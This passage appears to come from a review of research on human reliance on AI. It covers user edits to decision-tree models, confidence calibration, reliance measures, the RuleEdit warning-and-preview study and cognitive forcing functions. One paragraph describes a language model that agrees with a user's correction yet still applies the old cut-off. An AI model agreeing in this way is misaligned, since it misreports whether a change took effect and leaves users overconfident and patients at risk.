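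He et al. found that involving users helped fix flawed plans and execution errors but did not calibrate users' trust in the outcome. They suggest that plausible plans misled people into trusting agents that were wrong. Reading and editing a plan may not prevent this, since a clear, sensible plan can still lead an agent to book the wrong flight.

In some tasks, users also made the plans worse. If an agent then carries out the worse plan exactly, the edit does harm. Taking part took a lot of mental effort and lowered people's confidence in their decisions, whereas Hippo's users reported higher confidence. The tasks may explain the difference, because a wrong payment is easier to recognise than questionable advice about a friend. The change in confidence doesn't show whether people judged the AI's work more accurately in either study.

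### When an edit changes nothing

An edit that doesn't take effect can be worse than no edit, because it can change the user's behaviour without changing the model's. Suppose that 130 is the better cut-off for the clinic. Of the 300 patients over 50 with readings from 130 to 149, 210 have heart disease, but the old cut-off of 150 gives all 300 a low rating. The user knows that the system is unreliable in this range, so they review these patients by hand, catching 100 of the wrong ratings and missing the other 110.

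The user then changes 150 to 130, and the screen shows the new number. If the edit takes effect, the model correctly rates the 210 sick patients as high but also wrongly rates the 90 healthy ones as high. If the edit has no effect, all 210 sick patients still get a low rating, but the user believes the problem is solved and stops the reviews, so the number of sick patients missed rises from 110 to 210.

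A user who is right about 130 can still be over-reliant and overconfident. Accepting the new ratings without checking them is over-reliance, even though the user has rejected the AI's old rule. The user may also count the edit as a success and become more confident about making others, which is overconfidence if the edit did not work.

A language model can strengthen this false impression by agreeing with the correction. It might write that 130 is the proper cut-off and then still give a low rating to a patient with a reading of 140. Its agreement doesn't show that the edit worked, so the user has to check the new rating, and preferably the ratings of several other patients in the range.

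No study described here has measured how often people stop checking after an edit that failed. The Hippo participant who expected the answer to follow their feedback shows how this could begin, but that is only one remark. Users who notice that an edit has failed may instead trust the model too little. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues warn that repeating a mistake after a correction can severely damage trust, which could lead people to reject the model's good suggestions too.

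## What calibrated trust requires

Whether a user should accept a suggestion depends on how likely the AI and the user each are to be right about that case. Before making an edit, the user also has to judge how well the new rule will work in every case it applies to, including patients they have never met. Most of the evidence again comes from studies of advice.

### Choosing whom to trust case by case

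Suppose half of the clinic's patients are of a kind the user knows well. These invented figures show how often the user and the AI each rate the patients correctly.

| | User | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar cases | 85% | 75% |
| Unfamiliar cases | 55% | 80% |

A user who always goes by their own judgment is right 70% of the time, the average of 85% on familiar cases and 55% on unfamiliar ones. Always following the AI raises this to 77.5%, and following it only on unfamiliar cases raises it to 82.5%. No fixed level of trust can do better than 77.5%, so the last 5 points come from telling the two kinds of case apart.

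This was the policy of C26, a participant in the study by Chen and colleagues, who considered house prices a familiar area. But the houses in the task were in King County in the United States, and the participants came from a university that was apparently in Singapore, so what C26 knew about house prices may not have applied to those houses.

A user who sometimes mistakes one kind of case for the other loses part of the gain. If s is the share of cases of each kind that the user sorts correctly, the user's accuracy is 65 + 17.5s percent. Sorting at random gives 73.75%, and the user has to sort more than about 71% of cases correctly to do better than always following the AI. Overconfidence is the more harmful mistake in this example, because treating an unfamiliar case as familiar lowers the chance of a correct rating by 25 points, while treating a familiar case as unfamiliar lowers it by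 only 10.

The choice between the user's answer and the AI's matters only when they disagree. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 32.5% of familiar cases, and the user is right in 65% of those disagreements. They disagree on 47% of unfamiliar cases, and the AI is right in 77% of those. On a familiar case, a well-calibrated user who sees the AI disagree would keep their own answer, but their confidence in it would fall from 85% to 65%.

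### How an edit does on the cases it reaches

A single edit can change many predictions at once. Suppose the clinic has records of 1,000 patients, and 120 of them are over 50 with a blood pressure from 130 to 149. Lowering the cut-off from 150 to 130 changes the rating of all 120 from low to high. If 45 of them had heart disease and 75 did not, the edit corrects 45 ratings and makes 75 wrong. If the tree was right about 800 patients before the edit, it is now right about 770, so its accuracy falls from 80% to 77%.

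With only two possible ratings, an edit raises accuracy only if the old rule was wrong about more than half of the cases that change. Here it was wrong about 45 of 120, or 37.5%. This test doesn't depend on the tree's overall accuracy. A poor model can contain a good rule, and editing that rule will probably make the model worse.

A user who looks only at the AI's original mistakes cannot see that the edit has increased the total. The edit corrects 45 of the 200 original mistakes, so the user's list shrinks to 155. But it also spoils 75 ratings that were right and so were never on the list, which brings the true total to 230. Users can easily end up with a list of only the original mistakes, since noticing a mistake is a common reason for making an edit.

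Looking at a few cases of every kind is only a limited check on an edit. Participants in the CoExplain study saw 20 cases in each task. If an edit changes 12% of ratings, 20 randomly chosen cases will include only two or three that it affects, on average. Even if the user looked at ten patients drawn at random from the 120, there would be about a 12% chance that more than half of them had heart disease, which would make a harmful edit look like a good one.

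The user may be right about the patients they know and still write a bad rule. Suppose 40 of the 120 patients are of a kind the user knows, and 30 of those 40 had heart disease, compared with only 15 of the other 80. A high rating is right for 75% of the familiar patients, so the user's experience is sound. The edit does harm because it gives the other 80 high ratings too. Adding a condition that limits the new cut-off to familiar patients would correct 30 ratings and make 10 others wrong, raising accuracy by 2 points.

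Accuracy also counts every mistake equally. If missing a sick patient does more than 1.67 times (75 divided by 45) as much harm as giving a healthy patient a high rating, the original edit is worth making even though accuracy falls. The user therefore needs to judge how bad each kind of mistake is, as well as estimate how many there will be.

### Confidence as a guide to one's own chance

People rarely have a record of how often they are right about a given kind of case, so they go by how sure they feel. In *What the eyes, confidence, and partner's identity can tell*, participants judged the direction of moving dots, rated their confidence and then saw the answer of a human or machine partner. Their confidence was a better predictor of whether they would change their minds than the accuracy of their first answer or the difficulty of the task. Relying on confidence works well if people are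 surer when they are right.

Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves*, tracked people's confidence as they gained experience with an AI. After three practice puzzles, 100 participants looked for the best move in 30 chess puzzles, choosing their own move before getting help from an AI. At puzzle 20, the AI got better or worse, depending on the participant's group. *Experimental data on trial-by-trial AI assistance, feedback, human confidence and decisions* (2022) and *Data on human decision, feedback, and confidence* (2023) describe the data.

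Self-confidence played a large part in whether participants accepted the AI's advice, and those who were less sure of themselves accepted it more readily. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, quote Chong and colleagues' finding that when the AI performs badly, people often blame themselves and enter "a vicious cycle of relying on a poorly performing AI". A person follows a bad suggestion, learns it was wrong, loses confidence in their own ability and becomes more likely to follow the next one.

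The same cycle could arise in editing. If a user accepts an AI's change, adds one of their own and then sees accuracy fall, they can't tell from the drop which change was responsible. A user who blames their own change may give the AI more freedom in the next round. Nobody has tested this. A user can avoid the confusion by checking accuracy after each change.

Confidence may also be a better guide to some good decisions than to others. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, some participants gave an answer before they saw the AI's. They were surer of their final answer when they rightly rejected wrong advice than when they made either kind of reliance error. But when they rightly switched to the AI's answer, they were no surer than when they made an error. Users who relied on their confidence could undo a good suggestion as readily as a bad one.

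People also make assumptions about how likely the AI is to be right. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* reports six experiments that compared how much confidence people attributed to humans and to AI systems. People attributed more confidence to the AI in every experiment except one on recognising emotions, which suggests that these assumptions vary with the kind of task.

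Experience with AI changes these assumptions but doesn't always improve them. Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with the help of a human or AI aid. People with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little more tended to rely on it too much, but this levelled off among people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn had predicted this pattern, arguing that people with limited knowledge think they understand AI but don't yet recognise its limits.

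### When a person's confidence drifts toward the AI's

The case-by-case rule compares two separate estimates, so it stops working if one is copied from the other. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, tested whether this happens when an AI displays its confidence. They gave 270 people eight facts about a person, such as age and occupation, and asked them to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year and state how sure they were. Participants answered 40 questions alone, 40 with an AI and 40 alone again. The AI was right on 80% of its questions, and its average confidence was 80.4%.

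The average gap between participants' confidence and the AI's shrank by 0.42 standard deviations when the AI appeared, and was still 0.30 standard deviations smaller than at the start after the AI had gone. This happened whether the AI advised the participant, shared the decision or decided on its own while the participant watched. Confidence moved less among participants who learned after each question whether they had been right, and by the last stage their gap was no longer reliably smaller than at the start.

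Participants' accuracy did not change across the stages. Without help they were right about 64% of the time, so moving their confidence toward the AI's 80% made most of them more overconfident. For example, someone who is right 64% of the time and 72% confident is overconfident by 8 points, or by 12 if their confidence rises to 76%. During the stage with the AI, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but less confident than the AI. Another 25 were overconfident and more confident than the AI, so moving toward its confidence level would have improved their calibration.

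Li and colleagues measured calibration with the expected calibration error, which checks whether confidence matches accuracy at each level and not merely on average:

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

They sorted each person's N answers into four bands by stated confidence. n_m is the number of answers in band m, and the other two terms are the band's average accuracy and average confidence. Suppose someone gives 20 answers with 60% confidence and gets 80% of them right, then gives 20 with 90% confidence and gets 70% right. Their average confidence and accuracy are both 75%, so they seem well calibrated overall, but they are more confident on the questions where they are less accurate. The error in each band is 20 points, which makes the ECE 20 points.

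Before the AI appeared, more confident participants tended to be more accurate, though the correlation was only 0.17. In the later stages, the correlation was close to zero and no longer significant, so confidence had become a poorer sign of who was likely to be right. This mattered most when the participant and the AI shared the decision, because the computer then adopted whichever answer came with more confidence, a mechanical version of the case-by-case rule. Among these participants, those with larger calibration errors tended to be less accurate in the joint decisions, with a correlation of −0.43.

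It is not certain how much of the drift the AI caused, because no group answered all 120 questions without it. Most participants began less confident than the AI, so practice alone could have narrowed the gap by making them more confident. Li and colleagues point out that some people who began more confident than the AI became less confident, but very high and very low scores tend to be less extreme on a second measurement anyway. The timing is better evidence of the AI's influence, since the gap narrowed when its confidence scores appeared.

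CoExplain shows users the accuracy of each tree, not the AI's confidence in each rating. Seeing 74% under the AI's tree might draw a user's confidence toward that figure in the same way, but this would need a separate test.

Feedback seems to help by giving people something other than the AI to check their judgment against. *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* describes people who had to tell human writing from AI writing, some of whom were given the right answers as feedback. Average confidence was nearly the same in both groups, at 4.2 and 4.3 on a scale from 1 to 7. But people without feedback made the most errors when they were most certain, doing worse than if they had guessed, while those with feedback were usually right when they were very sure. A clinic that waits years to learn who develops heart disease would have to get this kind of feedback from old records.

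### Confidence after taking or declining advice

Li and colleagues' AI gave a number with each answer, but people who ask a language model for help often get a page of text without one. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked people to write plans for four events, such as a camping trip or a dinner party. Participants rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI from 1 to 7 before and after writing each plan.

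In the first study, 200 participants could ask for an AI's plan, and they did so for 81% of the events. They asked more often when they were confident in the AI and less often when they were confident in themselves. People who took the advice gained more confidence in the AI, while those who declined it gained more confidence in themselves. Either choice could make people more likely to repeat it, whether or not it had been a good one. But people who ask for help may differ from those who don't, so this study cannot show that the advice caused the changes in confidence.

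In the second study, 300 people were randomly assigned to receive either the AI's plan or no plan for the middle two events. Seeing the plan raised confidence in the AI. Colombatto and colleagues conclude that it also raised people's self-confidence, but the evidence for this is weaker. Average self-confidence after the task was no different in the two groups, but self-confidence beforehand predicted self-confidence afterwards less strongly in people who saw the plan (p = .042). This fits a rise among people who began unsure and a relative fall among those who began sure, rather than a general increase.

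*College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* found a clearer rise in confidence. Students who could use ChatGPT freely reported being 7.7 points more confident in their final decisions than students working alone. Those who judged more accurately how much they had relied on it also accepted less of the wrong advice, with a correlation of −0.44. Because the students' awareness and choices came from the same task, this does not show that greater awareness would have made them more careful.

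Colombatto and colleagues also removed important steps from the AI's plans to test whether people would notice. In the second study, people working alone included 24.7% of the removed steps in their plans, compared with 17.9% for people who saw the AI's version. Yet the plans of people who saw the AI's version were more complete overall, covering 55.5% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 43.5% for people working alone. A language model did the scoring, so the exact figures are less certain than the direction of the differences. Similarly, an editor could accept a tree that is better than their own but lose a question they would have thought to ask.

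On the fourth event, which everyone planned without advice, people who had seen the AI's plans were no more or less sure of themselves than the others. Li and colleagues found a lasting drift in confidence, but their participants saw 40 confidence scores in a row, while people in this study saw two plans on different subjects. An editor who works through many suggested thresholds is in a situation closer to that of Li and colleagues' participants.

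### Telling good reliance from good luck

A user can follow the AI for a good reason and turn out to be wrong, or follow it blindly and turn out to be right. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two rates that record how people respond when advice conflicts with their own first answer. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the definitions:

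- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers cases in which the person's first answer was wrong and the AI was right. It is the share of these in which the person's final answer is right.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers cases in which the person's first answer was right and the AI was wrong. It is the share of these in which the person's final answer is right.

We apply both rates to 4,000 of the clinic's cases, half familiar and half unfamiliar, using the accuracy figures from the earlier example and assuming that the user and the AI err independently. They disagree on 1,590 cases. The AI is right in 945 of these and the user in 645. The last two columns show measures, explained below, from *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*.

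| User's policy | Accuracy | RAIR | RSR | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses by type of case | 82.5% | 76% | 66% | 0 | 0 |
| Always follows the AI | 77.5% | 100% | 0% | 1 | 0 |
| Always keeps own answer | 70% | 0% | 100% | 2.5 | 0 |
| Follows the AI in a random 59% of disagreements | 74.4% | 59% | 41% | 0 | 1.6 |

Someone who follows the AI at random gets a RAIR and an RSR that add up to about 100%, however often they follow it. The user who chooses by type of case gets 142%, and the extra 42 points come from telling the cases apart. One rate is therefore hard to interpret without the other. Casolin and colleagues linked explanations with examples to more reliance on wrong advice (a lower RSR), but these explanations also gave a higher RAIR than explanations that listed important features. Explanations with examples may simply make people follow the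 AI more often.

A combined score for appropriate reliance can rise even when people are no better at rejecting wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice slightly less often with explanations (37.7% of the time) than without (40.0%), a difference that could be due to chance. The paper warns against taking the overall rise as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. When most advice is right, following it slightly more often is enough to raise the score.

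Luck also affects both rates, as the user who chooses by type of case shows. This user follows the best policy available, yet accepts 220 wrong AI answers on unfamiliar cases where their own first answer was right. Their RSR is 66%, so their over-reliance rate is 34%. Knowing only the type of case, nobody could have avoided those errors without giving up more correct answers elsewhere, so a score below 100% on either rate does not prove bad judgment.

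The *Decision Theoretic Framework* (Guo, Wu, Hartline and Hullman) compares people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. The baseline is the score from always following either the person or the AI, whichever is better overall, and is 77.5% here. The ideal decision-maker, who chooses the better source in each case, scores 82.5%. The difference of 5 points is the most that combining the two sources can add, and the framework uses it as the unit for measuring losses.

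Reliance loss is the drop in score from following the AI too often or too rarely. In this example, the ideal decision-maker follows it in 59% of disagreements. A user who always follows it scores 5 points below the ideal, a reliance loss of 1 unit. Discrimination loss is the drop in score from following the AI on the wrong cases. The user in the last row follows it as often as the ideal decision-maker but chooses the cases at random, and loses 8.1 points, or 1.6 units, which is more than the user who always follows the AI loses.

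In this framework, over-reliance means following the AI in a larger share of disagreements than the ideal decision-maker would. It describes a person's behaviour across many cases, while elsewhere the term usually means accepting a wrong answer. The user in the last row, for example, accepts many wrong answers but is not over-reliant in Guo and colleagues' sense.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and others in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. The original researchers suspected that explanations had failed to help because they made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI too often, but this accounted for little of the loss in performance. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Lowering people's general trust in the AI would have done little to fix that.

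In Lai and Tan's experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by also using their answers. Participants who were told how accurate the AI was lost less performance from misjudging when to follow it (discrimination loss) than those shown a heatmap of important words. Both groups lost a similar amount from following it too often or too rarely overall (reliance loss). Guo and colleagues suggest that explanations should help people recognise when the AI is likely to be right, instead of only describing how it decides.

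These results depend on how much the ideal decision-maker knows. For their main figures, Guo and colleagues treated the cases in each experiment as the whole population. When every case is different, an ideal decision-maker who has learned from those cases effectively knows each answer in advance. This sets an unreachable standard and can exaggerate the discrimination loss. They report that their conclusions held when they grouped similar cases together, which makes the standard more realistic.

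### Why neither measure fits an edit

RAIR and RSR give each decision the same weight, but edits differ greatly in how many patients they affect. Suppose an AI suggests nine good changes, which each add two correct ratings per 1,000 patients, and two bad ones. One bad change removes two correct ratings per 1,000 and the other removes 30. Two users accept all the good changes, and each accepts a different bad one. If we count each suggestion as one decision, both users have a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 50%. But if the effects add up, the user who accepted the smaller mistake gains 16 correct ratings per 1,000 patients and the other loses 12.

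Guo and colleagues' framework could account for this, because its outcome score could be the number of patients rated correctly or the harm avoided. Researchers would have to treat the user's tree and the AI's tree as competing recommendations for all the patients they cover. Even then, the framework assumes that accepting one recommendation does not affect the next, but in CoExplain each accepted tree becomes the starting point for later suggestions.

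An unprompted edit fits the two measures even less well because it involves no suggestion. Researchers could count the old rule as the AI's advice, so that the user who typed 130 rejected 75 right ratings and 45 wrong ones. But that user made one decision, not 120, and may have seen only a few of those patients. Judging that decision requires knowing how the user expected the new cut-off to affect the other patients, which neither measure records.

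## Warnings and previews before an edit is saved: the RuleEdit study

Lee and Teo (2026), in *RuleEdit*, added a warning and a preview to an AI system that rates how well stroke patients move. The warning flags ratings that are likely to be wrong. The preview shows users how a new cut-off would affect other patients before they save it. Lee and Teo tested the warning while people accepted or rejected single ratings, as in studies of advice, and the preview while the same people edited the system.

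The paper does not list a journal or conference, and there appears to be no peer-reviewed version. Lee et al. (2021) published an earlier system at CHI, a peer-reviewed conference. That system combined a machine-learning model with therapists' rules for stroke rehabilitation.

### How the warning works

Patients lift a hand to the mouth, as if drinking, while a camera tracks their joints. A neural network grades each movement 0, 1 or 2 for range of motion, which is how fully the hand reaches the mouth. It gives a second grade on the same scale for compensation, which is how much the patient uses other parts of the body to get the hand there, for instance by raising a shoulder or leaning forward. The data consist of 300 videos of 15 stroke patients and 60 videos of 10 healthy people. On people left out of its training, the network had an average F1 of 0.83 for range of motion and 0.81 for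 compensation.

RuleEdit also grades each movement with simple rules. Each rule uses two thresholds to divide one measurement into three grades. To give an invented example, a rule might give a 2 if the wrist ends within 10 cm of the head, a 1 if it ends 10 to 25 cm away and a 0 if it ends further away. The system learns the thresholds from data, and the study used the three rules that performed best. When the rules contradict the network, the screen flags the mismatch. If the network gives a 2 but the wrist stopped 18 cm from the head, the user has a specific reason to watch the video again.

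A low confidence score could also serve as a warning. Lee and Teo compared the mismatches with three such signals: the network's confidence in its chosen grade, the gap in probability between its two most likely grades, and how evenly it spread probability across all three grades. They also trained three copies of the network from different starting points and checked whether the copies disagreed.

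The RuleEdit study scored each signal by the area under its precision–recall curve (AUPRC). Calculating this involves ranking the cases from most to least suspicious and flagging them one by one from the top. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are really errors, and recall is the share of all errors flagged so far. The AUPRC is roughly the average precision as recall rises from 0 to 1. Suppose three of ten ratings are wrong, and a signal ranks them first, third and sixth. Precision at each error is 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6, which gives an AUPRC of about 0.72. A perfect signal would score 1, and a random ranking of a large set with the same share of errors would score about 0.3.

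The mismatches scored 0.64, compared with 0.46 to 0.49 for the three confidence signals and 0.52 for disagreement among the copies. Lee and Teo give no margin of error for these figures.

The rules may have done better because they are a separate source of information. When the network is confidently wrong, its confidence score gives no warning, but a measurement of the wrist can still contradict its prediction. The rules also seem more accurate than the network, with a score of about 0.91, though that figure may be too high because Lee and Teo chose the rules by their performance on held-out cases. If the rules are more accurate, the warning partly gives participants the output of a better model, and the rules might do well with no network or person involved. The study did not compare participants' results with those of the rules alone.

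### Fewer mistakes of both kinds

The 21 participants were 9 therapists with experience of stroke rehabilitation and 12 novices, who were other health workers and students. They first graded 14 videos without AI. They then made 14 decisions with the AI's help but no warnings, and 14 with both. The order of these last two sets varied between participants. In each set, the AI was right on ten cases and wrong on four. Participants always saw the AI's confidence and the three measurements that most influenced its grade.

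| | Without warnings | With warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before seeing the AI's grade | 67.69% | 67.86% |
| Correct after seeing it | 69.71% | 82.02% |
| Wrong AI grades accepted | 58.39% | 37.86% |
| Right AI grades rejected | 11.91% | 4.76% |
| Right answers changed to wrong ones | 12.72% | 4.72% |

The warnings raised final accuracy by 12.31 points (p < .001). The larger gain in the abstract, 14.16 points, is the difference in accuracy between the final answers of people who had both the AI and the warnings and the answers they gave before seeing either.

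Someone who accepted every AI grade would have been right on 10 of 14 cases, or 71.4%. Participants did slightly worse than this without warnings and about 11 points better with them. The paper's appendix instead gives the AI's accuracy as 70.76% without warnings and 73.00% with them, and does not explain the discrepancy. By those figures, participants scored about 1 point below the AI without warnings and 9 points above it with them. In Chen, Li and colleagues' study of tutors, however, people would have done better to accept everything, whichever explanation they saw.

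With three grades to choose from, a user can reject a wrong grade and still choose another wrong one, such as replacing a 2 with a 0 when the right grade is 1. When they had warnings, participants rejected about 62% of the wrong grades, and the accuracy figures imply that they then chose the right grade roughly three-quarters of the time.

Showing people whether parts of an AI system agree can lead them to accept more of its advice, whether right or wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that assessed photographs and technical details. Some also saw a separate verdict based on each source. Showing these verdicts raised acceptance of right advice from 69.8% to 74.7% but also cut rejection of wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%. The display changed people's decisions only when the two verdicts agreed.

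The researchers in that study deliberately made the AI right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts matched, so agreement was uninformative. In RuleEdit, errors were more likely when there was a mismatch, which may be why both kinds of mistake fell. But users cannot tell from the screen how reliably a warning indicates an error, and they may trust agreement between two parts of a system even when it doesn't make the AI more likely to be right.

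Even with warnings, participants accepted about 1.5 of the 4 wrong grades on average. Either the rules had made the same mistake as the network, so no warning appeared, or users saw a warning and accepted the grade anyway. Lee and Teo do not report how often each happened. Better rules would help with missing warnings, while a more prominent display or a clearer reason to doubt the AI might help with ignored ones. When the rules and the network are both wrong, the lack of a warning could also reassure users and make them more likely to accept the mistake. Researchers could check this by comparing how often people accept unflagged wrong grades with how often they accept the same grades when the system has no warnings.

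The results are less certain for each group separately. With warnings, acceptance of wrong grades fell from 57.67% to 43.89% among the experts (p = .40) and from 58.93% to 33.33% among the novices (p = .1), but neither fall was statistically significant. Each person saw only four wrong grades with warnings and four without. Rejection of correct grades fell significantly among the experts, from 13.60% to 1.11%, but the novices' fall from 10.64% to 7.50% was not significant. The clearest benefit for the experts was therefore less under-reliance, although both groups became significantly more accurate overall.

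The paper also has some inconsistencies. People either accept or reject a wrong grade, so the two rates change by equal and opposite amounts and the changes should have the same p-value, but the paper gives p < .01 for acceptance and p < .05 for rejection. It also reports the share of right answers that people changed to wrong ones under two names, with the same definition but different values. The version that isn't in the table above falls from 8.29% to 3.70%. The table's figures fit the accuracy results better. For example, without warnings, people changed 14.74% of their answers from wrong to right and 12.72% from right to wrong, which gives the reported gain of 2.02 points.

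### Previewing an edit

In the second part of the study, participants tried to improve the system. They could relabel a video when they disagreed with its grade, or edit the rules by choosing a rule and moving its thresholds. Each participant made six rule changes across three cases with each version of the preview.

A rule edit leaves the network as it was. RuleEdit averages the network's probabilities for the three grades with those from the rules, then chooses the grade with the highest average. Here is an invented case with equal weights:

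| | Grade 0 | Grade 1 | Grade 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Wrist rule | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Elbow rule | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Shoulder rule | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.125 | 0.50 | 0.375 |

The system gives this movement a grade of 1. If the user moves a threshold so that the wrist rule's probabilities become 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80, the averages become 0.125, 0.35 and 0.525, and the grade changes to 2. The edited rule is only one of four inputs, so the other three can outweigh it, unlike in CoExplain, where the user's tree becomes the whole network.

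Before the user saved an edit, both versions of the preview estimated how it would change performance. For a rule edit, the system recalculated the grades of cases it had held back from training. For a relabel, it used a quick substitute for retraining that gives each case the most common grade among the most similar cases. This produced one estimate for the edited patient and another for all patients.

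The fuller version added a map of the cases before and after the edit. The network turns each video into a long list of numbers, and the system compresses these lists into two dimensions so that similar movements lie close together. Each point on the map represents one side of a patient's body, and markers show the centre of each grade. A user who wants to change a grade from 1 to 2 can see whether the patient's movements resemble others graded 2.

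The system redraws the map using the user's own corrections, with a method that pulls cases of the same grade together, so even a wrong correction can make the groups look tidier. The map is therefore not an independent check on an edit, though Lee and Teo regard it as an additional one. Users could mistake tidier groups for support, just as they could when a model's output matches their judgment because it runs their rules.

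The table shows the change in performance, in percentage points, after Lee and Teo applied participants' edits.

| | Performance estimate only | Estimate and map |
|---|---|---|
| On the edited patient | +11.50 | +36.38 |
| Across patients | +2.38 | −5.05 |

The map more than tripled the gain on the edited patient. It helped both experts (a gain of 33.89 points) and novices (38.88 points). Everyone saw a performance estimate, so the study measures the effect of adding the map and cannot show whether a preview is better than none.

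An average gain of 36 points is possible only if the model started at about 64% accuracy or lower on those patients. That is well below its usual performance, probably because participants edited cases they disagreed with or that the AI had got wrong. The improvement would be smaller on patients the model already graded well. The figures for individual patients are also imprecise, because each stroke patient had about 20 videos and one video changes a patient's result by at least 5 points.

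Previews can also encourage overfitting if users keep whichever threshold gives the best estimate, like the clinic user who tried three cut-offs and locked 130. *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction* (2017) warns of this risk when users see statistics from the training data, and there is a similar risk with statistics from held-back cases. Lee and Teo do not make clear whether they tested the rule edits on different cases from those in the preview. If they used the same cases, the reported gains on edited patients are probably too high.

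### Why a good edit for one patient can fail on others

More detail about one patient can lead a user to an edit that suits only that patient. Suppose a rule counts a movement as compensation if the shoulder rises by more than 4 cm. One patient's shoulder rises by about 5 cm even when she uses her unaffected arm, so the rule often grades her wrongly. These invented figures show the effect of raising the threshold:

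| Threshold | Her videos graded correctly, out of 20 | Other patients' videos graded correctly, out of 280 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 cm | 10 | 230 |
| 5 cm | 14 | 232 |
| 6 cm | 18 | 215 |

A user with a rough preview might stop at 5 cm, which improves the patient's results by 20 points and everyone else's by less than 1. A user who can see exactly how the patient's movements group together might go on to 6 cm, which improves her results by 40 points but lowers everyone else's by about 5, because in most patients raising the shoulder more than 5 cm is a sign of difficulty. The user is right about this patient, and the edit does harm only when the system applies it to everyone.

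Lee and Teo tested edits across patients in two ways. For rule edits, they applied the rules written for one patient to the others. For relabels, they pooled everyone's corrections and retrained a single model. If a therapist labels one patient's raised shoulder as normal, a model retrained on that label may treat raised shoulders as normal in other people.

Retraining mainly harmed the grading of compensation. At best, pooled corrections raised performance on range of motion by 1.99 points and lowered it on compensation by 14.92, an average loss of about 6.46. Lee and Teo note that compensation must be assessed separately for each patient. A raised shoulder may be normal for one person and not for another, whereas reaching the mouth with a hand means much the same for everyone. Updating the two models separately, one of the safeguards Lee and Teo suggest, would have let them keep the small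 gain without the loss.

Both experts and novices made worse edits with the map than with the performance estimate alone. With the estimate alone, experts' edits raised performance across patients by 5.58 points and novices' edits made no difference. With the map, experts' edits lowered performance by 2.95 points and novices' edits lowered it by 6.46. Lee and Teo report that the overall difference between the two previews was significant in a test across participants. It is unclear how such a test could apply to the relabels, because pooling everyone's corrections produces only one model for each preview.

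*Orbit* (2024), a framework for designing ranking systems, shows users results for individual examples alongside totals, and the paper claims that this avoids the local decision pitfalls that Wu and colleagues described. RuleEdit's preview also included an overall estimate for relabels, but the pooled corrections still did harm. The estimate came from a quick substitute for the retrained model. It also covered only one user's proposal at a time, so nobody saw what all the corrections would do together.

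*Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) points out that users' rules can conflict, so a system that combines their edits needs a way to resolve conflicts. Lee and Teo took a majority vote when people labeled the same case differently. A vote cannot help when two users make correct edits for different patients but no single threshold suits both patients.

RuleEdit avoids much of this by applying a rule only to the patient it was written for unless someone extends it. This is practical in rehabilitation, where patients repeat the same exercise many times and a therapist can reuse the rule at each session. It would be little use in the heart-disease clinic if each patient came only once, because a cut-off of 130 for one patient would then only override a single rating.

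Lee and Teo studied only one exercise and evaluated the edits afterwards on stored data. No participant graded patients with an edited system, so the study does not show how an edit would affect later warnings. The warnings depend on the same kind of rules that users can change. If someone wrongly raises the shoulder threshold to 6 cm, the rule may start to make the same mistakes as the network, and the warnings that used to flag those mistakes would disappear.

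## Other proposed safeguards and the failure each can worsen

RuleEdit's warnings reduced both kinds of reliance error, probably because they pointed users to specific ratings that were likely to be wrong. Many other safeguards change people's general willingness to accept suggestions. A safeguard that makes people reject more suggestions of every kind reduces over-reliance but increases under-reliance, and one that makes them accept more does the reverse. Researchers have tested most of these safeguards on people taking advice about single cases, so their effect on editing is largely inferred.

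### Slowing down acceptance

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick decision and makes people think, such as a checklist or a compulsory pause. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three on 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested which ingredient to replace, but was wrong for a quarter of the meals.

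The three forcing designs made people click to see the suggestion, choose before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it. Two ordinary designs showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately. The figures are percentages. A "full answer" means the right ingredient to replace and the best replacement for it.

| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42 | 56 | 57 |
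| Right ingredient, when the AI was wrong | 49 | 8 | 27 |
| AI's wrong ingredient accepted | none | 64 | 48 |
| Full answer right, all meals | 17 | 35 | 33 |
| Full answer right, when the AI was wrong | 18 | 3 | 9 |
| AI's full wrong answer accepted | none | 30 | 26 |

Forcing reduced acceptance of the wrong ingredient from 64% to 48%, but the drop from 30% to 26% in acceptance of the full answer could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, people in the forcing groups still did much worse than people who had no AI.

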